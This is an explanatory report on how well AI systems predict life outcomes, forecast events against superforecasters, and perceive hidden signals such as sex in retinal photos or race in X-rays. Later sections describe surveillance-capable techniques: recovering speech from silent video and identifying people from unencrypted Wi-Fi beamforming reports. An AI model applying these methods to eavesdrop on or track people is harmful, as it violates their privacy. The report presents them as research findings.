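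Some outcomes were much easier to predict. Predictions of a teenager's height scored 0.62. A simple model using only the child's sex scored 0.33, and adding height at age nine raised its score to 0.62 as well. Predictions of household income scored 0.53. Height and income change slowly or in a regular way, and an earlier measurement provides most of the information needed to predict them.

### Who will have a child?

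A Dutch contest came closer to separating the possible reasons for failure. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers that covered almost 6 million.

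The organisers scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who really have a child. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model found 66% of the new parents, and 91% of the people it picked out did have a child, which gives an F1 of 0.76. The best register model scored only 0.59, despite having data on vastly more people. (The two scores aren't quite comparable, because births were more common in the survey group, but the register model also did worse when both were tested on the same people.)

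The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they planned to have a child. A model that used only the answers to that question scored 0.64, and most of the entries failed to beat it. The answers were more useful for prediction than decades of official records on tax, work, housing and family.

Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could do. They simulated people whose age, relationship and plans were fully known, and left three things to chance: how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives, and whether contraception fails. Even a model given everything except these chance events reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

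The gap between 0.59 and this ceiling is large for the registers but less certain for the survey, because the survey's test group had only 395 people and the margins of error overlap if one takes the lowest ceiling. The ceiling would rise if a medical test could reveal that a couple will take a long time to conceive. But the simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as whether a relationship survives.

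### Centaur and its critics

Predicting someone's next choice in a psychology experiment is a much narrower task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a large language model further trained on the results of 160 experiments. The data include more than 10 million decisions by over 60,000 people, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

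The AI model Centaur reads a description of a psychology experiment and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. In one experiment, the participant plays a game in which they choose between two magic carpets, land on a mountain and rub one of two lamps in the hope of getting coins. Centaur predicted choices better than existing psychological models, both for people whose data it hadn't seen and on some modified versions of the tasks. Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical paper, says that Centaur beat those models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

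Many of Centaur's critics object to the claim that it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. Even if both objections are right, Centaur's predictions are no less accurate.

Two other criticisms do matter for prediction. Sceptics told Science (2025) that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. A model that recalls more digits than any person can is wrong about what people will do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands a task's instructions or relies on superficial patterns in the data. If it relies on such patterns, it could fail when the situation changes, and most of life is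 less repetitive than an experimental game.

Researchers have begun to use language models to predict life outcomes too. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned official records into written life stories and reported that language models could use them effectively to predict who would move house. For *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter model on life histories from long-running surveys. The Dutch contest tested a language model trained on life histories against older methods on the same people. It scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winner, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

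### Missing data, weak models or chance?

Weak models look like the least important cause of these failures. In both contests, very different methods reached similar scores and made many of the same mistakes. Training the best Dutch register model on more than 100,000 people also improved it little. But the methods could all have missed the same thing, and Cantrell and colleagues didn't test the newest ones. A superintelligence would also have far more background knowledge for interpreting a questionnaire than a model that learns from a few thousand families.

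Missing data clearly matter. The Dutch registers didn't contain people's plans, and the American survey stopped six years before the outcomes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the American results partly to unrecorded events during that gap, and partly to outcomes that were rare and poorly measured. But some of those events may have happened by chance, and so far only the Dutch simulation has quantified any of this.

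A superintelligence with the same questionnaires would therefore probably do only somewhat better than the contestants. One that could also read people's messages and medical records might do much better, because it would learn about a new relationship or a lost job within days. But it still couldn't predict in January whether a healthy couple would conceive in March or October.

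## How AI forecasters compare with the best people so far

Forecasts of public events are easier to compare than forecasts of private lives, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions and be scored against the same outcomes. In mid-2025 the best people were still clearly ahead. Metaculus, the forecasting website, reported that its professionals had beaten the best AI systems by a margin that would occur by chance about once in 100,000 contests if the two were equally skilled. By late 2026 their results were too close to show which was better, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

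### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides their research. One of the strongest comes from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's program splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

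In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its explanation was that a treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses, enough people would have to use it, and someone would have to measure the fall in colds. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three could still be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

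Metaculus also runs simpler bots of its own, on about 30 lines of instructions. Each bot receives a summary of the news and writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. The instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot makes five forecasts and combines them. One of these bots came second of 96 in a 2025 tournament, but the best of them came 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers got better at building research programs around the same kinds of model.

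AI forecasters' main advantage over people is how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A year earlier, the forecaster had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

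Developers can also reset a bot and test it again on the same past event. They give it a snapshot of news from before the event, ask for a forecast, then change its instructions and ask again, as often as they like. A person who already knows who won an election can't forecast it afresh.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two types of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because they often require judgement about a one-off event, while doing well on dataset questions depends mostly on looking up a lot of numbers.

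AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on dataset and market questions combined. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

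The most serious caveat about ForecastBench is that its human forecasts all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have kept answering new sets since then, so ForecastBench has to compare scores on different questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, explains that for market questions the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's score on the same questions. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.022. Its lead of 0.005 is half of what perfect reasoning gained over a coin flip in the earlier 60% example.

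The comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2026 as in 2024. The method understates the AI forecasters' skill if traders using AI have made prices more accurate since 2024, and overstates it if the newer questions left more room to improve on the price. Dominus checked part of this and found that forecasters beat the market by more when its price is near 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by less than 0.001.

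### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. It objects that improving machines are being compared with a single measurement of people from two years earlier. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally argue with one another and revise. Experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. ForecastBench does use the superforecasters' median, which removes much of any one person's error, but taking a median doesn't let forecasters learn from a colleague who notices something everyone else has missed.

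Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can settle with a sports database. This is a good reason not to assume the results carry over to the clients' questions, but the company offers little evidence that AI does worse on those. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own work, though it admits the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

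The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the old design to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer an open contest in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

### Do the machines copy the market?

ForecastBench's market questions come with a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, where 1 would be a perfect match.

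Models forecast better when given the market price. ForecastBench ran its own plain models on the same questions with and without it. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the typical result was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9, according to Dominus, so the typical model did slightly worse than the price it was given.

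Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, looked significantly more accurate, but neither did once Dominus had corrected for the number of tests. About 90 entries might be roughly as good as the market, and if all 90 were exactly as good, luck alone would make about two of them look better. Dominus still takes both entries seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis, so they weren't just the luckiest of the many entries tested.

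The test is harder than Dominus's summary suggests, because it compares forecasters with the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-old price they had seen. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 239 score no better than the newer price, but only 204 score no better than the older one. The 35 entries that beat only the older price apparently improved on what they were shown, although some may have been lucky. However, many entrants can search the web, and a system that can look up the newer price should at least match it.

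The superforecasters also saw the old prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, since a careful forecaster working independently would often end up near a good price.

In July 2026, according to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before a cut in September 2025, they put the probability at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s. That is a small gain, because a forecast of 92% for an event that happens gets a penalty of only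 0.006 on the Brier scale, and the superforecasters would have received a penalty of 1 had there been no cut. But if Good Judgment is right about the whole series, the superforecasters found something that both the market and the AI missed.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

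Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score on a question was

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

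The last column of the table translates each average score into a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave 60% to the right answer.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 49% |
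| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 59.8% |

In July 2026, Good Judgment still described Metaculus's professionals as leading AI "by a large margin", which fits the first four contests but not the last two. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, with a *p*-value of 0.935. If two teams were equally good, one would lead the other by at least that much 93.5% of the time.

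This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be about 6 points better. Contests this short can't detect small differences. In the spring contest, scores typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next, so confirming a true lead of 1 point would take about 1,300 questions.

In spring the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the others, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

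In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four of them still did. Combining the bots' forecasts improved their performance a lot, but larger groups weren't always better. Wilson reports that all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, far below the best ten bots, because weaker bots pulled the combined forecast away from the stronger ones.

### Why an AI could win the Metaculus Cup

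On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

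AI's result in the Cup looks better than its result against the professionals, partly because anyone can enter the Cup and its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The professionals also competed as a team, and the median of ten good forecasts usually beats most of the individual ones. The Cup awards points to the forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest, which probably suits a program that can check the news all day.

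Luck also matters more in the Cup, which has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so whoever comes first is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such results exhibition matches, though its author no longer thinks anyone can easily dismiss AI forecasters. Metaculus (2026) lists the next Cup as ending on 1 January 2027.

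### Profits from trading

Some developers point to the money they have made. A Preseen developer says he turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on $100,000 it put into Kalshi, and told Alexander it was beating the stock market by 25%. The developers reported these figures themselves, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

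Luck could explain the most spectacular of these gains. A gambler who bet everything on a fair coin toss 16 times in a row, and won every time, would turn $35 into $2.3 million. The chance of that is 1 in 65,536, but in a big market with many gamblers, one of them could get that lucky. Luck would be a much less plausible explanation for a bot that made its money through many separate small bets, but checking that would take the full trading record.

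Even if the profit is real, it may not come from better judgement. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person might need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out the right price, while an AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. A bot could therefore make far more money than an equally accurate superforecaster. The Preseen developer doesn't expect to repeat his gains, because his bot has already taken the easiest profits and others have started competing for the rest.

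### What short questions leave untested

All of these contests test forecasts of whether something will happen, usually within months, but decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* summarises Alexander's conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute about the kinds of forecasts that nobody has tested well.

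A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The staff thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts are slow to check because researchers can score one only if its condition comes true.

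Causal forecasts are even harder. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then lasts another year. An accurate conditional forecast will give a recession a higher probability if the Democrats win, but that doesn't mean their victory would cause one. A forecaster can try to separate correlation from causation by also holding fixed the state of the economy before the election, then whether the country is at war, and so on. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to work through, but an AI could forecast them all at a somewhat higher cost.

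These answers are hard to check because the election happens only once. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times to see what the change caused. Freeciv is much simpler than the world, but researchers might learn from it how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones.

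Researchers would have to wait decades for the results of long-range forecasts, and the Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. An AI that knew nothing about recent decades could try to forecast them, but its developers would have to keep all information about what happened out of its training data.

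Good forecasters have a poor record on AI progress, which they have usually underestimated. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. If the institute is right, parity came within five months. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026, which Alexander counts among their failures.

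Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a few surprises are only weak evidence of poor forecasting. If the Cup and mathematics results were independent, both surprises would occur less than 1% of the time, but a single year of unexpectedly fast progress could easily cause both. Some experts therefore count the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as one large miss. Others suspect that the superforecasters' method is at fault. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly when a technology keeps producing results that have no precedent.

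AI forecasters may have picked up the same habit. The institute's staff told Alexander that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't help, because the system just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. If so, a system could match superforecasters on elections and oil prices and still be bad at predicting how quickly its own successors will improve.

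### Level off or keep rising?

Parity doesn't show whether AI forecasters' scores will level off or keep rising. If people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, AI would stop improving once it caught up with them. If the limit is much higher, AI would match people for a while and then surpass them. The results for 2026 could look the same in either case.

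Individual models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. At a similar rate, the bot team should have gained between 3 and 4 points between the spring and summer contests. It gained 1 point, with an uncertainty of nearly 4, so the result is consistent with both a steady rise and no rise. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander thinks the direction will be fairly clear by about then and settled a year later.

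Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters will improve further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they still fail to open some ordinary web pages, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters make. A system that matches the best people despite these faults should do better without them. Metaculus also compared eight models with versions of themselves that reasoned for longer, and the version that reasoned for longer did better every time. But these bots were weaker than the professionals, so the gains may shrink as systems approach whatever limit there is on forecasting accuracy.

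Another reason is that when two equally accurate forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts beats them both, so neither can be at the limit. The Brier score of the average is always better than the average of their scores, by a quarter of the squared difference between their probabilities. If one says 70% and the other 50%, the gain is 0.2² ÷ 4 = 0.01, whether or not the event happens. The professionals and the bots often disagreed by about ten percentage points in spring. If they are equally accurate, better forecasts were possible from what the two teams already knew, but a disagreement of that size guarantees an improvement of only 0.0025.

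## What machines already detect that people cannot, and what they miss

The best people and the best machines are now close at forecasting, but in perception each is far ahead on different tasks. A neural network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which doctors had not thought possible. Yet as recently as July 2026, leading AI models could not reliably trace a rope through a tangle.

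### Sex and age in a photograph of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina to look for eye disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients without telling it what to look for. They then tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. (The journal version appeared in 2018.)

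In the larger group, the network's estimates of age were wrong by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years if everyone were assigned the average age. For sex, the network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The network was much worse at predicting other measurements from the same photographs. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, it reduced the error by only 22% for systolic blood pressure and 9% for body mass index. A photograph that reveals one hidden fact may therefore reveal little about another. A better network might have found more, but only a test could show that.

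Some of the results may also just reflect the network's estimate of the patient's age. In predicting who would have a major heart problem within five years, the network had an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. But the patient's age alone scores 0.66, which is within the network's margin of error, so the photograph may have added little beyond age. According to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), later studies have used retinal photographs to predict smoking and high blood pressure, and one examined how much age and sex influence the other predictions.

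### Recorded race in an X-ray

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, in *Reading Race* (2021; journal version 2022), trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three collections that covered about 244,000 people in the United States. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and of 0.96 to 0.98 when each was tested on a collection it hadn't been trained on. AUCs for CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand were lower but still high, between 0.80 and 0.96.

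Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in such images, so Banerjee and colleagues looked for indirect clues. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of no more than 0.55, and the patients' diseases gave no more than 0.61. The networks still scored 0.94 or better when information about bone density was removed from the X-rays, and they still worked on cropped and noisy images. The researchers ruled out several explanations but did not find the right one. Hospitals might, for example, take or process the images of different patients in slightly different ways. If many hospitals did this in the same way, networks that relied on those differences would still do well when tested at a new hospital.

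The researchers were worried about how else a network might use a patient's race. They took a network trained only to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained just the new layer to predict race. The modified network reached 0.86. This shows that information about race was available inside the original network, but not that the network used it in its diagnoses. If such a network did use race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell.

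Other scans may not contain the same information. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier network that graded arthritis from knee X-rays and could not identify the patients' race. Such failures are probably underreported, because researchers who look for a hidden signal and find nothing are less likely to write it up.

### How a silent video can contain speech

Sound makes objects vibrate, but usually far too little to see. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed everyday objects with a high-speed camera while sound played nearby, then partly recovered the sound from the video. They recovered music from the leaves of a potted plant and speech from a crisp packet. The team said that people "didn't realize that this information was there" (IEEE Signal Processing Society, 2014).

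Suppose someone speaks near a crisp packet and its surface moves back and forth by a tenth of a micrometre, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. If each pixel of a close-up covers 20 micrometres, the printed pattern moves by 0.005 pixels. A pixel on the edge of a printed letter gets slightly brighter or darker as the edge moves across it, but the camera's random noise hides the change.

Averaging the brightness of the whole picture would not help. When a dark letter moves to the right, the pixels on its right edge darken and those on its left edge brighten, so the changes cancel. The program therefore has to turn brightness into movement before it averages. It describes each small patch of the picture as a sum of ripples of light and dark, and follows each ripple's phase, which is how far through its cycle the ripple is at a given point. If the pattern moves by *d* pixels in the direction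 of a ripple that repeats every *W* pixels, then

change in phase = 360° × *d*/*W*.

For a ripple that repeats every 8 pixels, a movement of 0.005 pixels changes the phase by 0.225°. The change has the same sign on both edges of the letter, so the program can now average it. If noise makes the phase in any one patch uncertain by 5°, averaging 10,000 patches reduces the uncertainty to 0.05°. The phase change is then 4.5 times as large as the uncertainty. The program gives more weight to patches with strong contrast, since a blank patch has no ripple to follow.

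The program does this for ripples of several sizes and directions and combines the results into one number per frame, which measures how far the object has moved. The sequence of numbers traces the vibration. After filtering out slow swaying and hiss, the researchers could play it through a loudspeaker.

The camera has to be fast because it must record more than two frames per vibration. At 4,000 frames a second, it can capture sounds up to 2,000 hertz, which covers much of speech. An ordinary video at 60 frames a second could not correctly capture anything above 30 hertz. A note of 440 hertz would look like a vibration of 20 hertz, much as a wagon wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly.

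Davis and colleagues got around this with cheap cameras, most of which record a picture row by row, from top to bottom, instead of all at once. A camera that records 1,000 rows in each frame and 60 frames a second takes up to 60,000 readings a second, each at a slightly different moment. However, a single row contains only a thousandth of the picture, so the noise in each reading is about 32 times as large. The method also works only if the whole object moves together.

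High-speed video needs bright light because, at 4,000 frames a second, each frame collects at most a sixty-seventh of the light it could collect at 60 frames a second. The method works best when the scene is bright, the sound is loud and the object is lightweight. Bonneel, in a review also titled *The Visual Microphone*, tested the published code and found that it left out the version for ordinary cameras and that some of the high-speed videos produced errors. These software faults don't cast doubt on the principle.

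### Bodies and identities in Wi-Fi signals

A Wi-Fi signal reflects off walls, furniture and people on its way to a receiver. When a person moves, the reflections change, which alters the strength and timing of the received signal. *DensePose From WiFi* (2023) describes a neural network that uses these changes to map the surface of a person's body. The network's design is based on a program that does the same with photographs, but its input comes from ordinary Wi-Fi adapters with simple antennas.

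The signal gives a very coarse picture. Its wavelength is about 12 centimetres, and with a bandwidth of 40 megahertz, its timing alone can separate two reflections only if their paths differ in length by about 7.5 metres. The network recovers finer detail by comparing many frequencies and several antennas, and by learning what bodies usually look like. It therefore fills in some of the detail, as software does when it sharpens a blurred face, and may do worse with an unusual pose. Moving the furniture also changes the reflections, which could make a network trained in one room less accurate.

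By 2025, researchers could identify people in this way too. Wi-Fi devices report to the router how its signal is reaching them, so that it can aim the signal better. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, in *BFId* (2025), point out that the devices broadcast these reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy* adds that the reports aren't encrypted, so anyone nearby can record them with a standard device. The team tested 197 people walking through a room, the largest group yet in research of this kind, and identified them with up to 99.5% accuracy without needing them to carry a phone.

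Random guessing would pick the right person out of 197 about 0.5% of the time, so the result is impressive. It is less clear how well the method would work in a railway station, where thousands of people walk past at once. A program can recognise someone's way of disturbing the signal only if it already has a recording of that person, and it would have none for most passers-by. Still, an employer or a café owner might easily collect such recordings. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2025), where the three researchers work, warns that authoritarian governments could use the technique to observe protesters, and calls for safeguards in the next Wi-Fi standard.

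### Typing from brain recordings

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested whether a system called Brain2Qwerty could work out what people had typed from their brain signals. The 35 volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the result. Some wore electrodes on the scalp (EEG), some sat in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields (MEG), and a few did both.

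Using MEG, Lévy and colleagues' decoder got an average of 32% of the characters wrong, and 19% for the best volunteer. Using EEG, it got 67% wrong. Surgeons can get better signals by putting electrodes inside the skull. In an earlier experiment that Lévy and colleagues cite, a person with such electrodes wrote 90 characters a minute with fewer than 6% wrong.

Brain2Qwerty works in three stages. The first network predicts each key from half a second of brain activity around the keystroke. A second adjusts the predictions to fit the rest of the sentence, and a language model then corrects the spelling. One volunteer was supposed to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). In the published example, the first stage produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii", the second "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo", and the third the correct sentence. The system got this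 sentence right even when the volunteer had mistyped most of its words.

So the final text is partly a measurement of brain activity and partly a guess at plausible Spanish, and it relies more on the guess when the measurement is poor. One volunteer's EEG recording of "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" was decoded as "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which consists of real Spanish words but has a quite different meaning. Even with MEG, the error rate was 68% for words that hadn't appeared in the training sentences.

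The system tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, which suggests that it relied mainly on signals for moving the fingers. Typing errors also affected its accuracy, and Lévy and colleagues take this as a sign that some higher-level thinking played a part too. But a person who sat still and thought about a secret would make no finger movements for the system to decode. It also decoded each sentence only after the sentence had ended, so it didn't work in real time.

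### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A network can score well without finding the signal its developers were looking for. In 2018, the doctor John Zech and colleagues tested networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that staff place in the picture. The pneumonia detectors often did worse on X-rays from a hospital they hadn't been trained on.

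The markers alone could raise a program's AUC well above chance. If each of two hospitals supplied 1,000 X-rays at these rates, 350 patients would have pneumonia, 340 of them at the first hospital. A program that rated every patient at the first hospital as more likely to be ill than every patient at the second would have an AUC of about 0.79 for the two hospitals together, without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

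This is called shortcut learning. The network learns something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere, like the white plate under the strawberries. A shortcut can be a real signal that people had missed, so it may look exactly like a discovery until someone tests the network in another place.

To decode words from brain activity, researchers usually cut the recording into pieces, each lined up with the start of a word, and give a network several pieces at once. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether the timing of these pieces alone helps identify the words. If two neighbouring pieces overlap a lot, for example, the first word was probably short. The paper replaced the brain signals with artificial ones that kept only the timing, and a network could still decode words clearly better than chance.

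Brain2Qwerty passed the same test. It got 34.9% of characters right with real MEG signals but only 6.8% with the artificial ones, on a measure that counts rare letters as much as common ones. Guessing would have got 3.45%. The timing contains a little information about what people typed, but most of the system's performance did not come from it.

This kind of check is the main reason to believe any of these results. Banerjee and colleagues similarly removed one possible clue after another and tested their networks at other hospitals.

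### Puzzles that children can solve

Unlike the single-purpose networks described so far, general AI models can answer questions about any picture, but they have long had trouble with very simple ones. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 visual puzzles that need almost no language or special knowledge, such as finding two identical shapes or following a line through a crossing. In January 2026, the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 49.7% of them, while adults solved 94.1%. In a smaller trial, six-year-olds were about 20% ahead of the model. The Decoder reports that on puzzles that involved counting stacked blocks, the best model got 20.5% right and people got 100%.

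Other studies found the same pattern at around that time. *KidVis* (2026) tested models on ten kinds of child-level task and found them far behind people. Researchers in Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the sort of test clinicians use on patients. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines, according to Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026).

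Those models are already old. In September, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 55 sets of visual tasks. The table shows some of Astra's scores and the human scores that the tests' designers had reported.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
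| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscope and pathology images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra does best on tasks that require understanding and reasoning about a picture, and worst on those that require exact measurement or expert visual judgment. In pathology images, it could often find a cell's nucleus but not identify its type. When Rasheed and colleagues asked it to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley using an image generator, the result looked convincing but showed five pins instead of the original four.

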